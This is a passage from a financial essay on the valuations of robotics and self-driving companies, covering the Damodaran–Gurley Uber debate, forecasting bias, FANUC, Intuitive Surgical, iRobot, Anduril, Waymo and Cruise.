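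|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $100 billion | – | 10% | – | $5.9 billion |
| Gurley, as Damodaran modelled him | $300 billion | ×2.25 | 40% | ×4 | $53 billion |
| Gurley's most cautious scenario | $450 billion | ×4.5 | 56% | ×5.6 | $147 billion |
| The scenario Gurley thought more likely | $1.2 trillion | ×12 | 21% | ×2.1 | $147 billion |

In proportional terms, the market definition accounts for a little over a third of the gap in Damodaran's version of the argument and more than three quarters in Gurley's preferred scenario. Gurley said that he was not arguing for any particular valuation, but his market size implies that Uber was worth $147 billion if Damodaran's profit assumptions are kept.

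### What happened to Uber

Damodaran soon moved towards Gurley's view. In *Up Up and Away*, written that December, Damodaran (2014) conceded that building the discussion around his own story had undercut his purpose. By September 2015, in *The Uber Phenomenon*, Damodaran (2015) had widened the market to $230 billion by adding other car services and logistics. He assumed it would grow to $618 billion in ten years and that Uber would take 25% of it. He also cut Uber's share of fares to 15% and its operating margin to 25%, because it was spending heavily to recruit drivers and faced well-funded rivals. His new valuation was $23.4 billion.

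The ten years he forecast are now over. The actual figures in the table come from the annual results Uber (2026) published in February. Gross bookings are everything customers pay through the app, including the drivers' share.

| | Forecast of June 2014 for year ten | Actual, 2024 | Forecast of September 2015 for 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross bookings | $17.9 billion | $162.8 billion | $154.5 billion | $193.5 billion |
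| Revenue | $3.6 billion | $44.0 billion | $23.2 billion | $52.0 billion |
| Operating income | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Operating income per $100 of bookings | $8.00 | $1.72 | $3.75 | $2.88 |

The revenue lines are hard to compare, because Uber now counts the whole payment as revenue in some countries and businesses. The other rows are more informative. In 2014 Damodaran underestimated bookings by a factor of nine and overestimated the profit on each dollar of bookings by a factor of almost five, so operating income was only twice his forecast. His second forecast of operating income, the number that matters most to shareholders, was very close.

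He greatly underestimated the cost of getting there. In his 2015 model, Uber lost about $2 billion in total between 2016 and 2019 and made money from 2020. Uber's actual operating losses from 2016 to 2022 were about $29 billion. The pandemic caused some of them, but much of the money went on discounts for riders and bonuses for drivers. Investors' money, as well as busier drivers, made possible the low prices that enlarged the market.

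Uber's private valuation reached $51 billion, then $66 billion and then $72 billion, according to DeChesare's *Uber Valuation*, and some enthusiasts talked of $1 trillion. Uber went public in May 2019 at $45 a share, or about $82 billion in total, though some private investors had paid more per share in 2016. On 4 November 2026 the shares traded at $71.04, valuing Uber at about $145 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.1% to $71.04 on Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026). Someone who bought at the listing price had earned a little over 6% a year by then.

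Investors who bought in June 2014 did better, but not as well as the rise in Uber's valuation suggests. The company is worth eight times as much as it was then, but their shares, bought at about $15.50 after adjusting for a later split, have risen only about 4.6-fold. Uber sold new shares to cover its losses, which reduced an original stake to a little under 60% of its former size. The gain is about 13% a year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned about as much with dividends reinvested, and it carried far less risk.

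Today's share price gives a rough check on the 2014 valuations of Uber. An investor who wanted a 12% annual return, and who somehow knew today's price, would have valued the company at about $20 billion in 2014, or about $25 billion using Damodaran's lower rates for the later years. The investors who valued it at $18 billion, including the new money, were about right. Damodaran's $5.9 billion was too low by a factor of three or four, and the $147 billion implied by Gurley's market estimate was too high by a factor of six or seven. This check relies on hindsight about one company that survived, and it assumes that today's share price is sensible.

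Gurley was right that taxi spending was the wrong measure and that cheaper, quicker rides would bring in new customers. Uber's bookings reached $59.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Rides account for about half of that. *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), a note for the research firm Morningstar, puts delivery bookings within $1 billion of rides. That puts rides at roughly $120 billion a year, which is more than Damodaran's estimate for the whole world's taxis in 2014 but less than half of Gurley's $250 billion, even before adjusting for inflation. Most of the rest is food and grocery delivery, which Gurley left out of his estimate and Damodaran treated as a speculative extra.

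Other parts of Gurley's case have held up less well. People have not given up their cars in large numbers, and Americans have more registered vehicles than they did in 2014. The network effect, in which each new rider and driver makes the service better for the others, gave Uber a dominant position in the United States but not everywhere. Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018. Damodaran was right that different companies would win in different places, though the winners differed more by region than by city.

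Uber is now solidly profitable, with operating income of $5.6 billion in 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About half of its 2025 net income of $10.1 billion came from a one-off tax benefit. Its market value was above $200 billion for a while in autumn 2025 but has since fallen to $145 billion, about 2.8 times its 2025 revenue. That multiple is lower than the 3.4 for American machinery makers and far below the 11.4 for software companies, even though Uber owns few cars and sells its service through an app. Its operating margin of only about 11% largely explains the low multiple.

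Driverless cars probably explain some of the rest. In early 2024, when the technology writer Siegler looked back at Damodaran's estimate, Uber was already worth more than $150 billion. Its operating income has multiplied since then, but its value has not. Szumski worries that Waymo is entering new American cities without Uber, which may force Uber to buy driverless cars itself. Damodaran raised a similar doubt in 2014 when he asked why Google or Tesla would leave much for Uber. Uber's record suggests that a physical AI company may find a larger market than estimated but keep only a modest part of it as profit. Competition and low fares passed much of the benefit to Uber's riders. Cohen and colleagues estimated that UberX was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. Uber lost money that year.

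### Why remembered cases mislead

People can cite mobile phones and Uber to dismiss a low estimate of the robot market. They can also cite Google, which Damodaran once valued at less than $15 billion, as om.co's *Predictions are a risky business* (2014) recalled during the Uber dispute. All three products became enormous, and people retell these stories because they use the products every day. They are less likely to retell stories about forecasts that were far too high, which are less entertaining and involve products few people now remember.

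*Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (1986), by the marketing professors Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson, reviewed forecasts of growth markets that American business publications had printed in the 1960s and 1970s. About half of the forecasts had failed, mostly because they were too optimistic. The forecasters were too impressed by a technology and didn't ask carefully enough whether customers would pay for it. AT&T made the same mistake with the Picturephone, a video telephone it launched in Pittsburgh in 1970. It expected a million to be in use by 1980, but the number never got much above 450. The self-driving forecasts of the 2010s were also too optimistic.

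These anecdotes don't show how often a product dismissed as niche becomes huge, which is what an investor needs to know. Suppose sceptics dismiss a hundred new products as niche, and four of them become huge. Someone who collects famous forecasting errors will see only those four and may conclude that sceptics are usually wrong, although they were right about the other ninety-six. Nearly every huge product once had doubters, but in this example a doubted product has only a 4% chance of becoming huge. Damodaran made a related point in his reply to Gurley, warning that investors often draw the wrong lessons from their past successes.

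Even a correct forecast of a large market does not show which company will profit from it. Lyft, Uber's American rival, served the same growing market, but its shares fell from $72 at its listing in March 2019 to about $15 at the end of 2023. Damodaran and Bradford Cornell have since argued that investors can overprice a whole sector by valuing several companies as winners when the market has room for only one or two.

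Still, in both cases a shortage of radio channels or taxi licences was holding sales down before the new service arrived, and customers were visibly waiting. People queued for a car telephone at twenty times the normal price, and Uber outgrew San Francisco's old taxi market within a few years of starting there. A robot forecast based on today's low sales may be too low for the same reason if something other than the robot's usefulness is limiting sales. That is plausible for driverless taxis, since regulators and fleet size limit how many rides people can buy. Humanoid sales are low mostly because the robots cannot yet do enough useful work, and a lower price will not fix that.

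## Robot makers with established sales: FANUC, Intuitive Surgical, iRobot and Anduril

Humanoid robots have almost no sales history, but other robots have decades of it. FANUC has sold factory arms since the 1970s, Intuitive Surgical has sold surgical robots since the late 1990s, and iRobot has sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, started only in 2017 but has revenue of about $2 billion a year. All four companies sell machines for specific jobs. Investors have lately valued them at between about half and about thirty times their annual revenue.

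### FANUC: a million robots, each fitted by hand

FANUC, a Japanese company, is the world's largest maker of industrial robots. It is also the largest maker of computer controls for machine tools, with about half of that market, according to Morningstar's *6954 - Fanuc Corp Analysis*. In the year to March 2026, its sales were ¥857.8 billion (about $5.7 billion) and its operating margin was 21.4%, according to FANUC's *Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026). Robots made up 44% of sales, controls 24%, service 16.5% and FANUC's own machine tools the rest.

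Google Finance (2026) put FANUC's market value at ¥5.88 trillion in early October, or about $38 billion. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), a study by an investment firm, put it at about $36 billion in the middle of the year, slightly below Figure's $39 billion. FANUC also holds about ¥0.7 trillion in cash, going by the figures in Stock Analysis' *Fanuc Corporation (TYO:6954)* (2026). Without the cash, investors value the business at about six times its revenue, well above the 3.4 times for American machinery companies, so they evidently think it is a good business. But FANUC's market value is less than a fifth of $200 billion, and even at the highest share price of the past year it was only about $55 billion.

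The main reason is that each sale brings new work. A factory robot arrives as an arm with no gripper or program for the job. Someone has to supply both, design the fixtures that hold the parts and the safety fence, and connect everything to the rest of the production line. Specialist firms called integrators do most of this work, which often costs the customer as much as the arm or more. According to Activant Capital, every new use of a robot over four decades needed its own full engineering effort. FANUC does some of this work too. In the *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2026), FANUC managers describe application teams in Japan, the United States, Europe and China, and a portable welding robot developed at shipbuilders' request.

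Serving another customer costs more with robot arms than with software, and robot arms lack a platform's network effects. A program written for a car plant won't work in a bakery, so FANUC's millionth robot took about as much work to adapt to its site as its thousandth. FANUC keeps its margin high by selling the standard robot and leaving the adaptation to integrators, but much of the customer's money goes to the integrators.

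FANUC earns little service revenue per robot, because a well-made arm needs little servicing. It has more than a million robots installed, so its service revenue of ¥141 billion comes to less than $1,000 a year for each one, and some of that revenue comes from controls and machine tools. Revenue per robot is low even though FANUC takes service seriously. At its Indian subsidiary, more than 40% of the staff work only on service.

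FANUC's sales also rise and fall with its customers' willingness to build factories.

| Year to March | Sales (¥ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 508 | 17.4% |
| 2021 | 551 | 20.4% |
| 2022 | 733 | 25.0% |
| 2023 | 852 | 22.5% |
| 2024 | 795 | 17.8% |
| 2025 | 797 | 19.9% |
| 2026 | 858 | 21.4% |

When FANUC's sales fell 7% in the year to March 2024, operating profit fell by about a quarter, because the company still has to pay for buildings and staff when its factories are partly idle. Even its managers find these swings hard to predict. In October 2025 they expected orders for controls and machine tools to stay roughly flat, citing American tariffs and geopolitical risk (FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2025)). In the quarter from April to June 2026, total orders reached a record ¥281.9 billion, up 37% from a year earlier.

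Little of that boom came from robots. According to FANUC's *Financial Results for the Three Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), orders for controls rose 64% and orders for machine tools almost doubled, while robot orders rose 8%. Robots supplied only about ¥7 billion of the ¥76 billion increase. Morningstar links the company's better prospects to spending on AI infrastructure, which would make this another investment cycle, perhaps a large one. *Fanuc Corporation Announces Increase In H1 Bottom Line* (dpa-AFX, 2026) gives a net profit of ¥112.6 billion for April to September, above the ¥92.1 billion that FANUC had forecast in April.

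Shareholders have stayed cautious. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook as costs and supply bottlenecks weigh* (Chiang, 2026) reported concern that the company had raised its operating profit forecast by only about 3% despite the record orders. In November, *Fanuc liefert, die Börse zögert* (Grimm, 2026), a German investment newsletter, still described the share price as lagging the results. FANUC's market value has grown by about 5% a year since 1992, according to Stock Analysis. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to grow from $38 billion to $200 billion.

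Robots that learn from demonstrations could change this. At its open house in May 2026, FANUC showed two of its arms folding T-shirts, a job they had learned from demonstrations and one that conventional programming handles badly. If robots can learn jobs in this way, each installation would need less engineering, so many more factories could afford robots and FANUC would sell more arms. Whether it would also earn more on each arm depends on who supplies the learning software, and Nvidia supplied part of it for the T-shirt arms.

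### What SoftBank agreed to pay for ABB's robots

Most robot businesses are part of larger groups, so the price of a whole one is rarely visible. In October 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy ABB's robotics division, one of the four big makers of factory robots, for $5.375 billion including debt. That was 2.3 times the division's 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion, on which its operating margin was about 12%. The Chinese appliance maker Midea paid a lower multiple, about 1.5 times revenue, when it bought the German company KUKA in 2016 and 2017 at a valuation of about €4.5 billion.

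Both buyers wanted robots for strategic reasons and could have paid more. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, called physical AI the company's next frontier when he announced the deal. Yet ABB was selling an installed base, a sales network and fifty years of know-how for about a seventh of Figure's valuation, which is evidence against the view that a physical AI company chiefly needs these assets. Figure's investors must believe either that its software will be worth far more than such assets or that the older companies will not manage to use similar software.

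### Intuitive Surgical: the sale that keeps paying

Intuitive makes da Vinci, a robot with several thin arms that a surgeon operates from a console a few feet from the patient. A system costs a hospital roughly $2 million, but the sale is the smaller part of the business. Intuitive (2026) reported the following split of its $2.89 billion revenue for the second quarter:

| Source of revenue, April–June 2026 | Amount | Share |
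|---|---|---|
| Instruments and accessories | $1.73 billion | 60% |
| Systems, sold or leased | $0.69 billion | 24% |
| Service | $0.47 billion | 16% |

The instruments are small scissors, graspers and needle holders that fit on the ends of the arms. Each contains a chip that counts its uses. After a set number, often between ten and eighteen, the instrument no longer works with the robot and the hospital has to buy another. Surgeons now perform more than 10,000 operations a day with Intuitive's machines, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026). At that rate, sales of instruments and accessories come to a little under $2,000 per operation. Hospitals also pay a yearly fee for maintenance contracts.

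Intuitive's instruments and service together bring in about $690,000 a year for every machine in use, counting both da Vinci and Ion, a smaller robot for lung biopsies. FANUC's figure is under $1,000. If Intuitive stopped selling robots, it would still have about $8.8 billion in yearly revenue for as long as surgeons kept using the ones they have. It is also leasing more of its robots. Of the 468 da Vinci systems it placed in the second quarter, 254 were under operating leases, and the rent on about half of those depends on how much the hospital uses the machine.

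Intuitive can keep a gross margin of about two thirds while selling instruments for da Vinci robots that hospitals already have, because competitors face several obstacles. American regulators cleared da Vinci in 2000, and a rival has to get its own robot cleared, typically for one group of operations at a time. Surgeons need dozens of operations to become proficient on a system, and young surgeons increasingly train on da Vinci during their residency. A hospital that switches also has to retrain nurses and technicians. Medtronic, one of the world's largest medical device companies, has spent years on a rival robot called Hugo, which is only now entering American urology, the specialty where da Vinci first became routine (Rallies.ai's *Intuitive Surgical Installed Base Up 13% to 10,763 in Q3*).

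The protection has weak spots. Intuitive lists domestic competitors in China among its risks. American hospitals have filed a class action arguing that it illegally forces buyers of its robot to take its instruments and service too. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took a $450 million charge for a litigation settlement, probably of this case, that still needs court approval. The charge is small compared with the revenue the settlement would protect, but a court order to accept other firms' reconditioned instruments could greatly reduce Intuitive's margin.

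Intuitive is the only company in this section that has been worth more than $200 billion. In January 2025, thirty years after its founding, its shares traded above $600, valuing it at about $215 billion. MedTech Dive quoted a price of $531.71 in October 2025, which valued the company at about $190 billion, and by 5 October 2026 it was worth about $145 billion, at $406 a share. Two weeks later the shares fell about another 7% in after-hours trading, when Intuitive narrowed its forecast of growth in surgical operations (BFM Bourse's *Intuitive Surgical*).

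Intuitive's revenue rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to about $11.6 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but investors pay less for each dollar of it. The company was valued at about 12.5 times revenue in October, down from nearly 26 times at the peak. At the peak multiple it would be worth almost $300 billion today. At the current multiple it needs about $16 billion of revenue to return to $200 billion, which it would reach in two to three years if it kept growing by 15% a year. So a robot company can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Intuitive probably will be again, but it took three decades and an unusually good position.

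### iRobot: fifty million robots and no protection

iRobot has sold far more robots than FANUC or Intuitive. It has sold more than 50 million, nearly all of them Roomba vacuum cleaners. Its revenue reached $1.56 billion in 2021, and its market value peaked that year at more than $3.5 billion. On 14 December 2025 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Its market value on the last trading day before the filing was about $140 million.

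Chinese competitors caused most of iRobot's decline. Roborock, Ecovacs, Dreame and others brought out new models faster and often charged less. From about 2016 they used lidar, which measures distance with a laser and lets a robot map a room quickly even in the dark. iRobot relied on cameras and did not sell a Roomba with lidar until 2025. Rivals also combined vacuuming and mopping in one machine earlier and better. By 2024 Roborock was selling more robot vacuums worldwide than iRobot. iRobot's revenue had fallen to $682 million, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, had dropped from about 45% in 2019 to about 21%.

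In August 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion. The European Commission objected that Amazon could use its online shop to disadvantage other makers of robot vacuums, and American regulators were also hostile. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024. iRobot had borrowed $200 million to keep operating while it waited, and it cut almost a third of its staff when the deal ended. In 2025 new American tariffs made the Roombas it imported from Vietnam more expensive. Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured most of them, bought the loan and then took over all of iRobot through the bankruptcy, which left the old shareholders with nothing.

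Colin Angle, who co-founded iRobot and led it until 2024, blames regulators for the company's decline. They did make things worse, since iRobot spent seventeen months unable to plan for itself and ended them in debt. But revenue had already fallen 30% in the quarter before Amazon made its offer, and iRobot lost $286 million in 2022. The sale would have saved the shareholders' money, but it is much less likely to have saved the Roomba's lead. Even Amazon's offer valued iRobot at only about 1.1 times the previous year's revenue.

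iRobot had some recurring sales because Roombas need new filters, brushes and bags. But any factory can copy a brush, and cheap ones are widely sold online. When a Roomba wears out after about five years, its owner can easily switch brands because doing so requires no retraining or regulatory approval.

Activant Capital treats iRobot as the clearest example of a robot maker without a technical advantage, and argues that the lasting advantage lies in the data a company's machines gather as they work. Activant is right about iRobot's lack of a technical advantage, but the company's history weakens the argument about data. iRobot's machines had cleaned and mapped millions of homes, more than any rival's for most of its history, and it had years of data on furniture, carpets and stuck wheels. Customers still left, because competitors could make robots that cleaned as well or better without that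 data. Data protects a company only if more of it makes the product noticeably better and competitors can't match that quality another way.

### Anduril: one very large customer

Anduril's first product was a surveillance tower for the American border, with software that distinguishes people from animals. It now sells drones, interceptors that destroy other drones, uncrewed submarines and a pilotless fighter aircraft. Its Lattice software connects most of these products. Some of its revenue comes from products that have little to do with robots, such as rocket motors and headsets for soldiers. Total revenue was about $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. The company is private, does not publish its margins and by most accounts still spends more than it earns.

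Anduril raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a post-money valuation of $30.5 billion, about 15 times its 2025 revenue. By early 2026, according to press reports, it was raising more at a valuation of at least $60 billion, about 30 times its 2025 revenue. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, was worth about 1.5 times its revenue at the end of 2025.

Selling to the government helps Anduril most by protecting it from Chinese competition, which ruined iRobot, because the Pentagon will not buy Chinese drones. Activant Capital argues that security clearances and classified programmes also shut out most domestic start-ups. Weapons that the armed forces adopt tend to stay in service for decades, during which the military pays for spare parts, training and upgrades.

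But the government is essentially the only domestic buyer, and it has great power over prices. Under the traditional contract, it pays a company's costs plus an agreed fee, which makes losses rare and high margins almost impossible. Anduril instead develops products with its own money and sells them finished at a set price. It can therefore earn more than the usual margin of about 10%, but it can also lose its investment when the government chooses another design. Reusing its Lattice software from one product to the next can also raise Anduril's margin, whereas a conventional contractor often bills for new code each time.

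Defense budgets change slowly, and the headline value of a contract can be misleading. In March 2026 the US Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over ten years, but the Army has not promised to spend that money. If it spent the full amount, the average would be $2 billion a year, about as much as Anduril's revenue in 2025.

The revenue Anduril would need to be worth $200 billion depends almost entirely on whether investors value it as a software company or a defence contractor. At the software multiple it needs about $18 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Pentagon spends on equipment each year, and very few companies have grown from $2 billion to that size in five years. At Lockheed's multiple it would need more than $130 billion, nearly twice Lockheed's own revenue. Foreign sales (Australia is buying the submarines) and rising defence budgets enlarge the market,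 but no plausible amount of either makes that much revenue realistic.

### Why the multiples differ

The table gives enterprise values where the figures allow, and the headline valuation for Anduril.

| Business | Value | Yearly revenue | Operating margin | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $30.5 billion (June 2025), then talk of $60 billion | about $2 billion (2025) | not published | 15, or 30 |
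| Intuitive Surgical | $138 billion (October 2026) | $11.6 billion (to September 2026) | 34% | 12 |
| FANUC | about $34 billion (October 2026) | $5.7 billion (to March 2026) | 21% | 6 |
| ABB Robotics | $5.4 billion (October 2025) | $2.3 billion (2024) | 12% | 2.3 |
| iRobot | about $0.3 billion (December 2025) | $0.7 billion (2024) | loss | about 0.5 |

Margins explain much of the difference in revenue multiples between the three profitable businesses. Investors pay about 35 times operating profit for Intuitive and about 28 times for FANUC, while SoftBank's price for ABB Robotics is about 19 times. Intuitive's revenue multiple is five times ABB Robotics', and its higher margin accounts for nearly two thirds of that gap in proportional terms. Faster and steadier growth accounts for the rest. Intuitive's da Vinci is less autonomous than a Roomba, since the surgeon controls every movement,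 so the higher valuation does not reflect cleverer robots.

The margin in turn depends on whether customers have to keep buying from the same supplier. FANUC's customers buy again when they build another factory, and Yaskawa or a Chinese maker can bid for that order. iRobot's customers bought a new robot every few years, often from another company. Intuitive's customers buy for every operation and cannot buy from anyone else, partly because of a chip that the company has to defend in court.

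Some start-ups plan to rent out robots for a monthly fee, and investors often value such revenue as if it were Intuitive's. Both are recurring, but much of the rental fee goes on the machine and its upkeep, whereas an instrument costs Intuitive perhaps a third of what the hospital pays. Rental customers can also leave when their contracts end. A humanoid that folds laundry for $1,000 a month has to compete with other robots that do the same, and Chinese makers such as Unitree already sell humanoids cheaply. Unless the customer's work has come to depend on one supplier, the rent will fall towards the cost of the machine.

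Anduril's multiple depends on growth that has not happened yet, so it reflects investors' hopes more than the economics of autonomous weapons. Investors once had hopes for the older companies in the table too. Intuitive has met most of them, but it still lost a third of its value in under two years because its share price had been based on even higher expectations.

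## Self-driving cars: Waymo and Cruise

Waymo is the specialised physical AI company closest to a $200 billion valuation. It started as a Google research project in 2009 and now sells rides in driverless cars. Analysts and investors have valued it at least seven times since 2017. The highest valuation dates from 2018, when Waymo had almost no paying passengers.

| Date | Value | Where the figure came from | Waymo's service at the time |
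|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $70 billion | Morgan Stanley estimate | trials near Phoenix |
| August 2018 | $175 billion | Morgan Stanley estimate | trials near Phoenix |
| September 2019 | $105 billion | Morgan Stanley estimate | about 1,000 users near Phoenix |
| March 2020 | about $30 billion | press report on a funding round | thousands of users near Phoenix |
| October 2024 | above $45 billion | press report on a funding round | 150,000 paid rides a week |
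| February 2026 | $126 billion | Waymo's announcement of a funding round | over 400,000 rides a week |
| December 2026 | about $140 billion | press reports of talks | over 500,000 rides a week |

### What changed investors' minds

Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst, published the first three figures. His $70 billion was more than the market value of Ford, GM or Tesla at the time, and he assumed that Waymo would make a profit from 2022, according to CNNMoney's *Google's self-driving car division valued higher than Ford, GM, Tesla*. By August 2018 Waymo was preparing to launch a ride-hailing service, and the bank had added more sources of revenue to its estimate. Rides accounted for about $80 billion of the new estimate, according to the fund manager Alphinity's *The world’s most valuable car company doesn’t make cars*. Trucks and deliveries accounted for $90 billion, according to Weiss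 Ratings' *100 Billion More Reasons Why Alphabet Spells Big Profits*. Waymo put its trucking project on hold in 2023, so about half of the 2018 estimate was for a business it no longer pursues.

Nowak's target price for Alphabet's shares included only $45 billion for Waymo, and the $175 billion was its potential, according to *Google-Parent Alphabet Gets Price-Target Hike On Waymo Prospects* (2018). The $45 billion estimate has held up surprisingly well. At a return of 10% a year, $45 billion in August 2018 grows to about $92 billion by February 2026. Adding the roughly $27 billion that Waymo raised in the meantime gives about $120 billion, close to the $126 billion valuation that investors agreed to. The same calculation starting from $175 billion gives about $385 billion, about three times that valuation. The close match is partly luck, but it is a reason to ask of any large estimate whether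 the analyst would pay that price today.

In September 2019 Nowak cut the estimate to $105 billion. He wrote that the bank had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). A robotaxi with an employee at the wheel costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so each year of delay meant another year of losses.

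Six months later Waymo sold shares to outsiders for the first time. The company declined to give a valuation, according to Axios' *Waymo raises $2.25 billion to fuel its self-driving tech plans* (2020), but the Financial Times put it at about $30 billion, a figure repeated in CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020). The technology had barely changed since Nowak's $105 billion valuation. The early weeks of the pandemic probably lowered the price a little, but the main difference was that these investors were risking their own money.

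Waymo's earlier investors waited a long time for a gain. The company raised another $2.5 billion in June 2021, shortly after the departure of several executives revived doubts about whether the service could grow, Reuters reported. By October 2024 it was carrying passengers without safety drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a new round valued it at more than $45 billion including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Waymo Valued Above $45 Billion After Funding* (2024). Much of that increase was cash from investors. If the 2021 round also valued Waymo at about $30 billion, an existing share had gained only about a fifth in four and a half years.

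Then Waymo's share price rose about 2.4-fold in sixteen months. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports that rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million, and that its cars had 90% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Investors could now see paying customers and a safety record. Someone who bought in 2020 had roughly tripled their money by February 2026, a return of about 20% a year. The same money in the S&P 500 would have grown about 2.5-fold.

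Outside investors had less influence on Waymo's $126 billion valuation than the size of the round suggests. Alphabet was going to provide about $13 billion of the $16 billion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026). Outside investors therefore paid about $3 billion for roughly 2.4% of the company. Some of them are experienced and invested large sums, so the price is some evidence of Waymo's value, but a parent company that buys most of the new shares is not an independent judge of what they are worth.

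In December 2026, Blackstone and Sequoia discussed leading a purchase of employees' shares that would raise Waymo's valuation by only 11%. Since February, Waymo had started service in many new cities and enlarged its fleet by about a third, but rides had grown by only about a quarter.

### Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's self-driving unit

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016 and kept control of it. In January 2021 GM announced a funding round of more than $2 billion, joined by Microsoft, Honda and others, that valued Cruise at $30 billion, about the same as Waymo's reported value the year before. That October GM (2021) told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion of revenue a year by the end of the decade. GM's total revenue had averaged about $140 billion a year.

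At its height, Cruise ran robotaxis in cities including San Francisco, Austin and Houston (Wessling, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*, 2024). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first accounts to regulators left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company then halted its service across the country, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine over its false report (AP, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, 2024).

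GM kept funding Cruise for another year, then ended funding for the robotaxi in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing number of competitors, and said the decision would save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. That total revenue was less than 1% of what GM had said Cruise might earn in a single year.

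A year later Waymo was negotiating a valuation about 40% higher than GM's market value. *Google’s Waymo Scores $100B Valuation, About 40% More Than GM* (Starkman, 2025) took this as evidence that GM had given up too soon, which is doubtful. Cruise had fewer than a thousand cars and no permit to carry passengers in its home city, and catching up would have been expensive. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo now loses about $8 billion a year, while GM's net profit in 2024 was about $6 billion. Few owners other than Alphabet could afford to wait fifteen years for a business to work.

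Ford and Volkswagen had already closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion (Lienert and White, 2022). A Ford executive called an urban robotaxi "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, cited an estimate that companies had invested more than $100 billion in the technology without anyone finding a profitable business at scale (Covering Companies, 2022). One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's self-driving unit had spent $2.5 billion by the time Uber handed it to the start-up Aurora in 2020, according to Activant Capital.

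Investors had valued Argo AI and Uber's unit at about $7 billion each. A fund that bought 1% of all four companies at these prices would have paid about $740 million. Its Waymo stake would have been worth about $880 million in February 2026, a total gain of 19% in five or six years, ignoring what some investors in the other three recovered. The fund would have owned the winner and correctly predicted that robotaxis would work, but its annual return would have been lower than the current yield on government bonds. This is an example of the sector-wide overpricing that Damodaran and Cornell described.

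### The "passenger economy"

Very large market estimates accompanied the prices of that period. In June 2017 Intel predicted that self-driving vehicles would create a "passenger economy" of $800 billion a year in 2035 and $7 trillion in 2050. Three months earlier, Intel had agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance chips and software, so Intel had a reason to want the market to look large.

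The research firm Strategy Analytics (2017) defined the passenger economy to include indirect savings, which cover time no longer spent driving, higher business productivity, and lower costs for emergency services and traffic congestion. These benefits could be large, but a commuter who gains an hour a day would not pay Waymo for most of its value. About $3.7 trillion of the total was for consumers' use of transport services, which is closer to revenue. That is still about thirty times what people now spend on Uber rides worldwide.

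No one can check Intel's first number until 2035, but company forecasts with nearer dates already look poor. In 2018 the bank UBS predicted that Waymo would have $114 billion of revenue by 2030, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Could Hit $114 Billion In Revenue By 2030*. To reach that, Waymo would need to multiply its present revenue by more than 200 in four years. Yet UBS valued Waymo at $75 billion in its central case, well below Morgan Stanley's $175 billion, so its analysts evidently did not fully rely on their own revenue forecast.

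### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It had about 2,500 a year ago, so it would have to grow several times faster to reach that target. It operates in 15 American cities. In February it said it was laying the groundwork for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, but it has opened fewer than half that many. It plans to expand abroad to London and Tokyo next, then Munich in 2027 and Singapore in 2028.

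The safety record is the best evidence for the business. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but the sample is large and American regulators require robotaxi operators to report crashes. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars also cause fewer deaths. American drivers kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to kill only about three people over this distance.

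The cars still make mistakes that people would not. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a section closed for construction and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Federal regulators are also investigating how the cars behave around school buses, as Dina reported.

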